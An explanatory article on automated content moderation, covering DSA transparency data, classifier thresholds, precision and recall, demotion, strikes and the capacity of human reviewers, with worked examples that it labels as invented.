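# Automated content moderation: the capacity of human review and the limits of appeal

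## What does automated moderation decide, and in what sense does it govern?

Automated content moderation is the use of software to find posts and accounts that may break the law or a platform's rules, and to restrict them. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and other large platforms use it.

In an ordinary case, someone posts a video of a street fight with a comment condemning it. A classifier, a program that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule, gives the video a high score for violence, and the platform hides it within seconds. The platform tells the user which rule it applied and offers an appeal. If the user appeals, a reviewer or another program looks at the video again. Otherwise the video stays hidden, and perhaps nobody at the platform ever watches it. The decision to hide the video is automated because software made it and applied it before any person had judged the case.

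Critics once hoped that automated moderation would be temporary. One month into the COVID-19 pandemic, when platforms were rapidly automating, York and McSherry (2020) set out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*. Six years later, York and McSherry (2026) conceded in their title, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, that it would not be temporary.

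Moderation has four stages. In detection, a classifier or a complaint flags a post. In the queue, flagged posts wait for a human reviewer, but software can act without one on a post whose score passes a set threshold. In the decision, software or a reviewer restricts the post or leaves it unchanged. On appeal, the author asks for the decision to be reviewed.

Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Keller and Barata's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* describes it as an overhaul that keeps key structures of the EU's eCommerce Directive of 2000 and gives online services both immunities and obligations. A platform must let anyone report content they consider illegal. When it restricts a post or an account, Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons by the date the restriction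 begins, if it has the user's contact details. The user can then complain to the platform or turn to an out-of-court dispute body. Under Article 24, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, platforms must also file their statements, without personal data, in a public database. They also report totals, once a year for most services and twice a year for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains.

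A platform may restrict a post on its own initiative after its systems detect it. It may also act on a notice from a user or organisation alleging that the post is illegal. Notices from trusted flaggers, which are expert bodies approved by a national regulator, get priority. Finally, a public authority may issue a removal order, which tells the platform to take down specified content by a deadline. An order leaves the platform little to decide, but when it acts on its own initiative, it has usually written the rule, found the breach and chosen the penalty.

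Where the records are usable, they show that platforms take most moderation action on their own initiative. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected all 630 million statements of reasons that eight large social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025. On Facebook, 99.9% of the statements recorded action on the company's own initiative under its own terms, or about 184 million restrictions, a million a day. Notices from users and organisations led to 186,213 restrictions, and notices from trusted flaggers led to 809. The own-initiative share was also above 99% on Instagram, Pinterest and TikTok. Other platforms' entries are harder to interpret. Leaving advertisements aside, YouTube filed about 170,000 own-initiative statements but claimed nearly 30 million such actions in its own report. The comparison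 excludes removal orders because the database has no separate label for them.

### The restrictions, and which of them a user can notice

Besides removal, the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical manual for the database, lists disabled access, demotion, age limits, limits on interaction, labels, and the suspension or termination of accounts. The table shows the main visibility restrictions, which limit who sees a post or an account. In the last column, the entries for removal, suspension and demotion follow Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* (2023); the others are inferences from how each measure works.

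| Restriction | Effect | Can the author notice it without a message from the platform? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nobody can open the post | Yes: views and replies stop, and a friend can check |
| Account suspension | The account and its posts become unavailable | Yes, for the same reasons |
| Warning screen | Viewers must click through a notice first | Usually, by looking at the post from another account |
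| Country block | People in certain countries cannot open the post | Only with help from someone in one of those countries |
| Age restriction | Younger users cannot see the post | Seldom, since adults still can |
| Demotion | The post stays online but ranks lower or drops out of recommendations | Rarely |

Demotion is hard to notice because a post's reach goes up and down anyway. A fall in views might come from a sanction, a bored audience, stronger competition or a change in the ranking formula for everybody, and most platforms show authors little more than total views and reactions. Drastic forms are easier to detect. Researchers have built tools that check whether Twitter's search has dropped an account altogether, but they would miss a gradual slide down the rankings. Payment restrictions can be just as hard to notice. Leerssen notes that until 2018 YouTube did not tell video makers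 which of their videos had stopped earning advertising money. Once it did, they protested loudly about inconsistency.

Demotion is also hard to define, because every ranking puts some posts near the bottom, and a post that few people want to see has not been penalized. Leerssen starts from the relevance score that a recommendation system computes from users' engagement, and counts any later adjustment that lowers it as demotion. By this definition, a platform sanctions a popular post if it cuts the post's score because a classifier found it "borderline", but a dull post that scored low from the start is merely unpopular.

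Platforms apply demotion mostly to borderline posts like these, which a classifier flags because they seem misleading, risky or offensive enough to hold back, but which don't warrant removal under the platform's guidelines. In *Do Not Recommend?*, Gillespie (2022) observed that public debate had concentrated on removal while reduction, Gillespie's word for demotion and similar measures, was becoming common. Executives have presented demotion as milder than removal. Leerssen doubts this, because users cannot contest a restriction they don't know about, and the most debatable cases end up under the least visible measures. Platforms do have a reason to keep demotion secret, since a spammer who learns of it can open a new account or probe the classifier for gaps. The DSA requires a statement of reasons for demotion, as it does for removal, except when the content is deceptive, high-volume and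 commercial.

### The claim that moderation governs

A platform writes rules for speech, applies them to particular posts, punishes breaches with anything from a lower ranking to expulsion, and hears appeals. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) gave an early and detailed account of this as a system of government, using interviews, archived material and internal documents about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Klonick found detailed rulebooks, trained moderators who applied them, and regular revision under pressure from states, the press and outside groups. The companies had come to stand between the state and speakers. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, had already called the company "more like a government than a traditional company", saying that it was setting policies for a large community.

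Klonick opens with an example of this power. In the summer of 2016, a witness streamed the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile on Facebook Live. The video disappeared while it was still streaming, and Facebook's systems kept it from the public for a few hours. It returned with a warning about graphic content, and Facebook blamed a "technical glitch" without saying more. The footage later contributed to a national argument about policing.

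Gillespie's book *Custodians of the Internet*, published the same year as Klonick's article, takes a sociological approach. Gillespie argues that moderation shapes social norms and public discourse, and that it gets too little public scrutiny given these effects.

Newspaper editors, however, have always chosen what to print, and rejecting a letter does not amount to governing its writer. A platform is likewise a private company that chooses what to carry, under terms that its users accepted. US law encourages this through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which gives platforms broad immunity for what their users post, partly so that they can remove offensive material without taking on a publisher's liability. Treating platforms as the state would also have a drawback. In its review of Klonick's article, Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that the US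 government cannot penalise most harassment, hate speech or falsehood. If Facebook were bound by the same limits, it would have to drop many of its rules on those subjects.

The reply is that platforms differ from newspapers in scale and in how much people depend on them. No newspaper rejects a million letters a day under a single set of rules. A writer rejected by one editor can try another paper, but a person expelled from a dominant platform loses an audience that may not exist elsewhere. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social media, and Justice Kennedy's opinion counted social media among the most important places for exchanging views. The ruling is good evidence that people depend on these services, but it restrained a state, so it does not show that the companies owe them constitutional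 rights.

US courts had tried to treat platforms as state actors, broadcasters or editors, and Klonick thought these analogies should largely be dropped. Klonick was concerned that users would lose a fair opportunity to take part and had no direct way to hold the company to account. *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, in the *Columbia Law Review*, similarly complains that private bureaucracies govern users "arbitrarily and without due process and transparency". Understood this way, the claim that platforms govern survives most of the objection that they are exercising editorial rights, because a company can be within those rights and still hold enough power over speech that people may reasonably expect reasons and a hearing from it. Klonick hoped that platforms would make such changes themselves before they were regulated. The EU has since legislated, and the DSA's duties apply whether or not anyone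 thinks of a platform as a government.

### Government de facto

In Klonick's account, trained human moderators applied the rules, but AI increasingly does this work. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put AI's share of its content review at 50% and expected it to grow by the end of the year. The target for specific content formats was more than 90%, according to the *Financial Times* report summarised in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

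Automated moderation governs *de facto* in the sense that thresholds and defaults settle most outcomes, even if the platform promises human judgement in its written policy. Suppose that a classifier hides 1,000 posts, users appeal 40 of those decisions, and a reviewer restores 15 posts. The platform can truthfully say that users have a right to human review, yet no person has looked at 960 of the posts, and 985 stay hidden. Likewise, a post that breaks the rules but scores below the classifier's threshold stays up by default unless somebody reports it or a reviewer happens to reach it.

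It is hard to tell from official figures how much moderation works this way. The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms over six months, and classes 43% of decisions as fully automated. But most of those statements have little to do with speech. The monthly counts in *EU DSA* show that a few marketplaces dominate the volume. Google Shopping alone can account for hundreds of millions of product delistings in a month.

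Social media platforms label automation inconsistently. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta's own transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, even though it made them almost instantly after the posts appeared. People are unlikely to have worked that fast, so the labels probably understate how much software decides.

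None of this means that automated decisions are worse than human ones. Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone. Meta replied, in a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Such a comparison depends on which mistakes are counted.

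### Precision and recall

In a set of ten posts, four break a rule. The software hides three of those four, along with two posts that do not break the rule, and leaves the fourth rule-breaking post online. Precision is the share of hidden posts that broke the rule, here three out of five, or 60%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software hid, here three out of four, or 75%. If the two hidden posts that did not break the rule are also lawful, hiding them is over-removal.

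If the platform raises the threshold so that the software hides only the two highest-scoring posts, and both break the rule, precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 50%. The software no longer hides any post wrongly, but it leaves up half of the posts that break the rule. Authors' appeals can reveal wrongly hidden posts but not missed ones, because an author whose rule-breaking post stays up has no reason to appeal.

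In figures that Trujillo and colleagues reproduce, Facebook reported 96% precision and 52% recall for the second half of 2025. Taken at face value, this means that four in every hundred restrictions were mistaken and almost half of the rule-breaking material went undetected. Facebook also reported that its accuracy, the share of all classifications that were correct, rounded to 100%. If the three figures describe the same posts, rule-breaking posts must be very rare for all three to be true. When nearly all posts are harmless, software that correctly leaves them alone will score close to 100% on accuracy even if it misses half of the rule-breaking ones.

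## How does a post get from detection to a decision?

A platform may suspect a post because it matches a known file, a program gives it a high score, someone reports it, or the account behind it behaves oddly. What happens next depends mainly on how likely a breach seems, how serious it would be and how many people are about to see the post.

### Matching against known files

The simplest method compares a new upload with material that the platform has already judged. Software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from each file and compares the hashes. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it catches only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays similar when somebody crops or compresses a picture. The software measures the distance between the new hash and those on its list, and treats anything close enough as a copy.

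Meta matches web addresses, text, images, audio and video on Facebook in this way and typically removes identical or near-identical copies, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Platforms identify terrorist and copyrighted material largely by matching hashes, while hateful content may need a combination of software and human review, according to Papaevangelou and Votta's *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025).

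A fingerprint doesn't record why someone posted the file, so a news programme that shows part of an extremist video can match the same entry as a supporter's repost. A mistaken entry on the list does more damage than a single wrong decision, because the software repeats the mistake for every copy. Meta says it reviews an entry again if its numbers look abnormal, for example if many users appeal successfully, but by then the entry has already caused some wrongful removals.

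### Scoring new material

Matching cannot find a threat that nobody has posted before, so platforms also use classifiers. Reviewers at Meta record which rule each violating post broke, and their labels become training examples. The classifier learns which features of a post go with which label, then scores new posts. The platform can read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of a breach only if it has checked that about nine in ten posts with that score broke the rule.

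A conventional classifier learns the rule only through examples, so when the platform changes the rule, it needs new labels and more training. With a large language model, the platform can write the rule into the prompt instead. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the procedure. The prompt, q, joins an instruction, the written policy and the content. The model then estimates

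P(y = 1 | q),

the probability that the content violates the policy, given that prompt. It returns a label, the probability and its written reasoning. The example prompt in the paper also contains the account's name, biography and stated country, so identical words could get different scores when they come from different accounts.

OpenAI's moderation model, gpt-oss-safeguard, takes a policy from the developer and returns a decision with an explanation. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a prompt still cannot fully govern what such a model does. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs (insults that the targeted group now uses with pride), supports this. It found that no system reliably agreed with the judgement of the communities concerned, and that all of them failed most on language reclaimed within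 Black communities. Only the systems with a policy in the prompt could be steered at all, and adding explicit definitions changed their justifications more than their decisions. A model can therefore produce an explanation that closely follows the written rule even when the rule had little effect on the decision, which is a problem if the platform passes that explanation on to the user.

In July 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* still listed cost, bias and weaker performance outside English as reasons why platforms had not widely deployed these models on their own. Meta had moved faster, with AI already doing half of its content review. Drawing on the *Financial Times*, heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta first used Google's Gemini, with training that included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals,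 and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says its newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. The 98% figure doesn't measure how well the systems perform in each language.

### Reports and account signals

Most removals happen before anyone complains. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reported a proactive removal rate of 99.1%, according to BOL News' *TikTok updates users on policy enforcement in Q4 2025 results*. User reports matter most for the posts that software misses. People can evade filters deliberately by writing in "algospeak", replacing letters with emojis or non-Roman characters that a human reader easily understands.

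Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid, a German organisation that supports people affected by digital violence, reported 301 posts on five platforms to test how the platforms would respond. Its lawyers had judged all of the posts very likely to be illegal. According to HateAid's *Rights without reach*, in 2024 TikTok gave no decision for at least three months on 71% of the reports about algospeak. The sample was small, and HateAid does not call it representative.

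A user can report a post as a breach of the platform's rules or, under Article 16 of the DSA, as illegal. The DSA requires the platform to acknowledge the report and give a decision only when the user reports the post as illegal. On Facebook, HateAid needed five clicks to report a threat under the platform's rules and at least fifteen to report it as illegal.

Facebook received about 654,000 user notices of illegal content in the EU in the first half of 2025. Meta first checks each reported post against its own rules and considers the law only if the post passes. About 121,000 notices ended in removal under the rules and about 5,200 in a restriction for illegality. The remaining 81% led to neither. Some of those notices must have been mistaken or malicious, but HateAid's experience suggests that others were well founded. Across the five platforms, fewer than half of its reports led to removal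 at the first attempt.

Account signals describe how an account behaves, regardless of what it posts. Meta limits how fast an account can post or perform other actions, because an account that leaves hundreds of comments in a minute is probably a bot, even if each comment is harmless. Such signals can lead a platform to terminate the whole account. Facebook terminated 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, and software terminated 105.4 million of them.

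### Two thresholds

Once a post has a score, the platform needs a rule for acting on it. A common design has two thresholds, for example 0.95 and 0.60. With these, a post that scores 0.97 comes down automatically, one that scores 0.75 joins the review queue, and one that scores 0.30 stays up unless something else draws attention to it.

Platforms rarely publish their thresholds, but Meta has described how it handles posts that are very likely or very unlikely to break a rule. Its systems estimate the likelihood of a violation and act without a reviewer if the estimate is high enough. WYSU (2025), a US public radio station, reported that Meta also uses language models to screen out of human review posts that it is "highly confident" break no rule. The company said that this lets reviewers concentrate on posts that are more likely to be violations. Clearing a post in this way is also an automated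 decision.

Meta first runs a new tool in a mode that only logs what the tool would have done. Reviewers check the logged results against current posts, since performance on old training material can be misleading. After launch, engineers watch the number of actions and appeals and the rate at which appeals succeed. Even with these checks, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025, the company disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

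The share of cases that software handles alone varies enormously from rule to rule. These are Meta's figures for ordinary posts, excluding advertisements and Marketplace listings, that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025:

| Rule | Posts removed | Share removed by automation |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
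| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All removals, including other rules | 23.8 million | 81% |

Nudity can mostly be recognized from the picture alone, but whether "I'm going to kill you" is a threat depends on who wrote it to whom. Nearly nine in ten of Facebook's removals for violence and incitement were not automated. Across all categories, 81% of removals were automated, but that share falls to 66% without spam.

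### Why rare violations produce so many false flags

Classifiers don't separate good posts from bad ones cleanly, so the middle band between the thresholds isn't small. Because violations are rare, the consequences are worse than you would expect from a classifier's error rate.

In this invented example, a platform receives 100 million posts a day, of which 0.5%, or 500,000, break a rule. Its classifier catches 90% of these, which makes 450,000 correct flags. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 99.5 million posts, which adds 497,500 false flags. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 450,000 out of 947,500, or 47.5%. More than half of the flagged posts break no rule, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one in 200 such posts.

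In general, if b is the share of posts that break the rule, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of innocent posts that it wrongly flags, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Because very few posts break the rules, even a low false-positive rate flags many innocent posts. If the platform cuts that rate to 0.05%, the false flags fall to 49,750 and precision, the share of flagged posts that are violations, rises to about 90%. This assumes that the classifier still catches 90% of violations, so the platform needs a better classifier and not just a higher threshold.

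The improved classifier's precision drops back to 64% when a violation occurs in only 0.1% of posts. Real violation rates are roughly this low. TikTok's removals in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 0.5% of uploads, BOL News reported, though the share removed is not the same as the share that broke the rules. Meta estimated the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%, and that of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11%. Meta measures prevalence by views rather than posts, so its figures give only an idea of the scale.

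The example also shows how automatic removal changes the review queue. Suppose 400,000 of the original 947,500 flags score above the upper threshold, where precision is 98%. The software removes those posts, 8,000 of them wrongly. The other 547,500 flags go to reviewers, but because the software has already taken the easy cases, only 58,000 of these, or 11%, are real violations. With so many harmless posts in the queue, a second program that clears them, like the one Meta described, is very attractive to a platform, and its mistakes matter.

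### The order of the queue

The queue is too large to handle first come, first served, so Meta ranks items by severity, virality and likelihood of a violation. It prioritizes posts that could lead to offline harm, such as those about terrorism or suicide, and posts that are spreading quickly.

One crude way to combine these factors is to multiply them. In another invented example, a graphic video has a 60% chance of breaking a rule, a severity of 5 and 50,000 expected views, which gives it a priority of 150,000. A spam post with a 90% chance, a severity of 1 and 1,000 expected views gets 900. A comment threatening one person, with a 40% chance, a severity of 50 and about 20 expected views, gets only 400, which wrongly places it below the spam. A platform can avoid this misranking by moving severe categories ahead of others or giving them their own queue.

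Reach still counts for a lot, with good reason, because removing a viral post prevents more exposure than removing one that everybody has already scrolled past. This puts people at a disadvantage when a post harms them badly but few others see it. Demoting a post while it waits for review may also delay that review. Demotion lowers the post's expected views, and if the ranking formula uses those views, the post moves down the queue. No platform has published enough about its ranking to show how often this happens.

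### Demotion at lower confidence

A post in the middle band can do harm while it waits. Demotion allows the platform to limit that harm in the meantime.

The usual justification is that a wrongful demotion does less harm than a wrongful removal. Suppose a platform considers a wrongful removal nine times as bad as leaving a violating post online. It should then remove a post only if the chance of a violation is above 90%, since at 90% removing the post and leaving it up have the same expected harm. Now suppose demotion cuts a post's views by 80%, and so prevents 80% of the harm. If the platform considers a wrongful demotion no worse than the harm a correct one prevents, demoting is better than doing nothing once the chance of a violation passes 50%.

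But that result depends on how much harm a wrongful demotion is assumed to do. If an innocent author who loses 80% of an audience suffers 80% of the harm of removal, the harm and the benefit shrink together and the threshold stays at 90%. A lower threshold for demotion is justified only if, compared with removal, the harm to authors shrinks by a larger proportion than the benefit to everyone else. The platform has an incentive to assume that it does, because authors seldom notice a demotion and therefore seldom protest, even when it harms them substantially.

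Meta states that demoting a post does not mean it broke the Community Standards, and it classes demotions under separate distribution guidelines. Most Facebook demotions in the EU in the first half of 2025, about 9 million, were for misinformation that fact-checkers had rated. Software applied 78% of these, and all but 26 of the roughly 1.22 million demotions in the other categories Meta lists.

Facebook demotes doubtful posts more often under some rules than under others. For violent and graphic content, it demoted nearly eleven times as many posts as it removed. For bullying and harassment, it removed more than 1.3 million posts and demoted only 2,119. Where demotion is rare, a post with a low-confidence score apparently waits for human review or stays as it is.

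### From single decisions to suspension

Many platforms record a strike against an account when they find that one of its posts broke a rule. As strikes accumulate, the penalties typically grow from a warning to a temporary loss of features and then to suspension. Article 23 of the DSA similarly requires platforms to warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

TikTok escalates in this way on its livestreams. According to its press release *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*, published by Zawya, the company warns creators whose streams may break its rules on earning money, and may suspend their ability to earn if they change nothing. In the second quarter of 2025 it took action, including warnings, against 2.3 million livestreams by just over a million creators.

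Software can apply a penalty to an account as well as make the decisions that led to it. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed monetization tools from publishers and creators in 68,273 cases for violations of the Community Standards. Meta lists all of these removals as automated but does not show how many of the underlying violations a person had confirmed.

Because strikes add up, a platform's error rate matters more than a single post would suggest. Suppose every flag from the invented classifier leads to a strike, and three strikes within 90 days lead to suspension. Someone who publishes 250 innocent posts in that time has a 13% chance of suspension if the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent posts. At 0.05%, the chance is about 3 in 10,000, so a tenfold reduction in false flags makes wrongful suspension more than 400 times rarer.

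That calculation assumes errors are independent, but in practice they cluster. If someone habitually uses a reclaimed slur or documents a war, the classifier can misjudge their posts repeatedly for the same reason. That person may get three strikes from the same repeated mistake, while most other people never get any.

### How much is automated

Platforms must state for each decision in the DSA's public database whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. In the data that Trujillo and colleagues collected for the second half of 2025, TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way. This gap is far too large to be explained by any plausible difference in how these companies work.

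TikTok's figures are the most consistent. According to its own report for the same six months, as quoted by Social Media Today, automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review. For the first half of 2026, the company reported about 104 million removals in the EU, 94.1% of them automated, according to Social Media Today. Worldwide, software detected and took down 87% of the videos TikTok removed in the last quarter of 2025, according to BOL News. The EU share may be higher partly because the EU total includes comments.

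TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025, and the figure for the second half was about 112 million. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the later total counted comments for the first time. It also covers advertisements and shop listings. Most of the fourfold rise could therefore come from a change in what TikTok counts.

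For Meta, it is unclear what "partially" automated means. When Trujillo and colleagues combined the database's fully and partially automated entries for the second half of 2025, the result was fairly close to the share that Facebook had reported as solely automated. The two sources therefore roughly match on how often software was involved but differ on whether a person was involved too, which is what a user with a hidden post would want to know.

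"Automated" has no obvious boundary once software reuses human decisions. Meta says that it reviews all Article 16 notices manually, but when several people report the same content, it applies the first reviewer's decision to the later notices. Calling this manual review seems fair, since a person has judged the content. It would be less fair if a reviewer looked at one copy of a video and the company then removed a thousand copies that different people had posted for different reasons. Under a strict definition of manual review, which requires a person to judge each case before software acts, those removals would be automated.

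X's claim to make near-instant decisions by hand is the least believable. Almost all of its roughly 220,000 statements for the second half of 2025 concern synthetic media. Papaevangelou and Votta noticed in data from 2023 and early 2024 that the labels contradicted X's transparency reports, in which the company acknowledged using automated tools. The database also omits most of X's moderation actions. X reported taking 20.9 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service, but Trujillo and colleagues found no corresponding statements. They suspect that separate teams prepare the two kinds of disclosure.

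Pinterest has the widest gap between its statements and its own report on the use of automation. It labelled 99% of the statements as cases in which people detected the content and software played a part in the decision, but the report attributed very high levels of action to software alone. For advertising on YouTube, the two sources give nearly the same number of actions but very different shares involving automation. Miscounting cannot explain that difference, so they must label automation differently.

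The people who report posts may not learn about automation either. Article 16 of the DSA requires a platform to tell them if it used automated means to handle their notice. In HateAid's test, TikTok decided 62% of reports after exactly 30 minutes in 2024, and 36% in 2025. Other decisions arrived after exactly 1 hour and 30 minutes, or 1 day, 7 hours and 30 minutes. None of the replies mentioned automation. X decided 30% of reports in less than ten minutes, and one report in each year within a minute, although it says people oversee all of them.

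HateAid infers that software made many of these decisions. That is hard to dispute for X's fastest replies. TikTok's half-hour pattern is weaker evidence, because a system that sends decisions in batches would produce the same intervals even if people had made them. TikTok has said that software first checks each report of illegal content against its guidelines, and that a moderator considers the law only if the software finds no breach. That explains some of the automation, but not why TikTok left it out of its replies. Facebook, where Meta claims to use manual review, took a median of 9.2 hours to act on Article 16 notices.

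### Speed and territory

Automated decisions also tend to be faster and more uniform across countries. Papaevangelou and Votta examined 439 million statements that eight platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. Platforms applied 99.13% of the decisions across the EU or the European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X varied their decisions noticeably by country. At TikTok and YouTube, decisions for individual countries were more likely to involve people and to take longer. TikTok's median delay for decisions specific to France exceeded 30 days, and some medians at YouTube exceeded 100 days.

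Platforms choose which cases to automate, so differences in speed and geographic reach between human and automated decisions don't show that people are inherently slower or that software treats everybody alike. Software is suited to clear breaches of global rules, and those decisions apply everywhere, whereas a complaint under French defamation law needs someone who knows that law, and the decision may affect only France. The hard cases would probably take longer whether a person or software handled them. Software can also apply different rules in different countries. Facebook and Instagram restricted more than 27 million items worldwide under local laws in the second half of 2025, and Meta says that some countries oblige it to make such restrictions automatically and at scale. Automated blocks in Indonesia were numerous enough to noticeably change the global total.

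The EU database cannot show how well automation handles different languages, because platforms need not record the language of the content they restrict. It also gives little information about which rule was applied. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate that over 99.8% of statements rest on the platform's own terms rather than a law. The database's categories overlap, so a platform can correctly file a nudity decision under either a specific heading or "other violation" of its terms. The database also has no field for the score a post received or the threshold it crossed.

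## How much can human reviewers check, and how quickly?

The number of reviewers a platform needs depends on how many items it wants them to check, how long each item takes and how much of the day they spend reviewing:

reviewers on duty = items per day × seconds per item ÷ productive seconds per reviewer per day.

The invented platform receives 100 million posts a day, and its classifier flags 947,500 of them. If a reviewer needs 60 seconds for each flag and has six productive hours a day, with breaks, training and meetings filling the rest of the shift, they can check 360 flags a day. The platform would then need about 2,600 reviewers on duty every day to check every flag. If they work five days a week, it would have to employ about 3,700, and more to cover holidays and sickness. Reviewing all 100 million posts at the same speed would require about 278,000 reviewers on duty every day.

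The 60 seconds and the six hours are made-up figures, and platforms rarely publish real ones. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated how many people Twitter, now X, would have needed to review hate speech. They assumed that a reviewer gets through 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds, and that three reviewers judge each tweet, which makes 108 seconds of work per tweet. At that rate, the 947,500 flags would need about 4,700 reviewers on duty. The study's review process is also an assumption, and the researchers made it more demanding than what platforms probably do. Tweets are also short. A reviewer can't watch all of a ten-minute video in a minute, so a video platform must either allow more time or let its reviewers skip through.

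Platforms more often publish how long they take to resolve a report, including the time it spends waiting. In the second half of 2025, the social app Jodel received 675,077 reports of discrimination and violence in Saudi Arabia and resolved them in 31 minutes on average, according to Jodel's *July 2025* (2026), which excludes actions by automated models. That is about 153 reports an hour, with an average of 79 open at once. If reviewers had spent the full 31 minutes on each report, an average of 79 people would have been working at any given time, day and night. Some of that time was surely spent waiting, so the real number was probably much lower.

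### After a sudden event

Posts arrive unevenly. After an attack or a disputed election result, a platform may have to deal with several days' worth of difficult posts in an hour.

Suppose a team can review 40,000 items an hour and normally receives 38,000. Then a burst of 200,000 extra items arrives. The team has a spare capacity of only 2,000 items an hour, so it needs 100 hours, more than four days, to catch up. In general,

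hours to catch up = extra items ÷ (hourly capacity − normal hourly arrivals).

Even if the team drops all other work, it needs five hours to review the burst, which is longer than some laws allow. During those five hours, 190,000 ordinary items pile up, and the team needs another 95 hours to clear them. The priority rule changes which items wait, but the team is behind for 100 hours either way.

Ranking posts by urgency can still be very useful. If 10,000 of the extra items show live violence and the software detects them, reviewers can check them all in 15 minutes. But the software can misrank a dangerous post. And if urgent posts keep arriving, reviewers may never reach those at the bottom of the queue unless the platform moves posts up as they age.

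When a team has little spare capacity, a small change in its total capacity can greatly change how long items wait for review. With 5% more capacity, the team could review 42,000 items an hour. Its spare capacity would double, so it would catch up in 50 hours instead of 100. With 5% less, it would have no spare capacity and would never catch up.

No platform could keep enough people on hand for every peak, though. To finish the burst and the ordinary work within one hour, the team would have to review 238,000 items. At a minute each, that would take almost 4,000 people working at the same time, compared with its usual 667. A platform can borrow reviewers from other teams, but only if they know the rules and can read the language.

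### How many reviewers there are, and in which languages

Article 42 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to report their human moderators by official EU language but does not set a minimum number. In January 2025, Virkkunen confirmed in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the DSA has no specific rules on moderation resources, although it requires platforms to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately.

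| Company | Period | Moderators for the EU |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Last quarter of 2023 | 6,287 |
| TikTok | First half of 2024 | 6,354 |
| TikTok | December 2024 | 5,807 |
| TikTok | Second half of 2025 | 3,674 |
| TikTok | First half of 2026 | 3,738 |
| Meta | March 2026 | about 7,700 |
| Meta | First-half 2026 reports | about 5,900 |
| Apple (App Store) | August 2026 | 687 |

TikTok lost 41% of its EU moderators in about two years. Its two earliest figures come from Euronews (2024), and the December 2024 figure comes from Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. Social Media Today reported the figure of 3,738 and an increase of 64 over the previous six months, which implies 3,674 for the second half of 2025. Based on figures in Drecksler (2026), Meta lost nearly a quarter of its moderators in a few months. The Apple figure comes from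 Rijo's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (2026).

TikTok has one moderator for about every 51,000 monthly EU users, and Apple's app store has one for about every 223,000. These ratios don't show that Apple is more thinly staffed, because its reviewers look at apps and advertisements, which arrive far more slowly than videos. Apple also leaves decisions about advertisements to people, but bad ones still got through. The advertisements in Rijo's headline had appeared 12.3 million times by the time Apple removed them.

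The load formula gives a better estimate of how much TikTok's moderators could check. If they work five days in seven, about 2,670 are on duty on an average day. At a minute per item and six productive hours each, they could check 961,000 items a day. However, the 5.9% of EU removals that TikTok did not automate in the first half of 2026 came to only about 34,000 a day, or 13 for each moderator on duty. Moderators must therefore spend most of their time on other work, such as posts that they leave up, appeals and quality checks, or take much longer than a minute over each case, but TikTok's totals do not show which.

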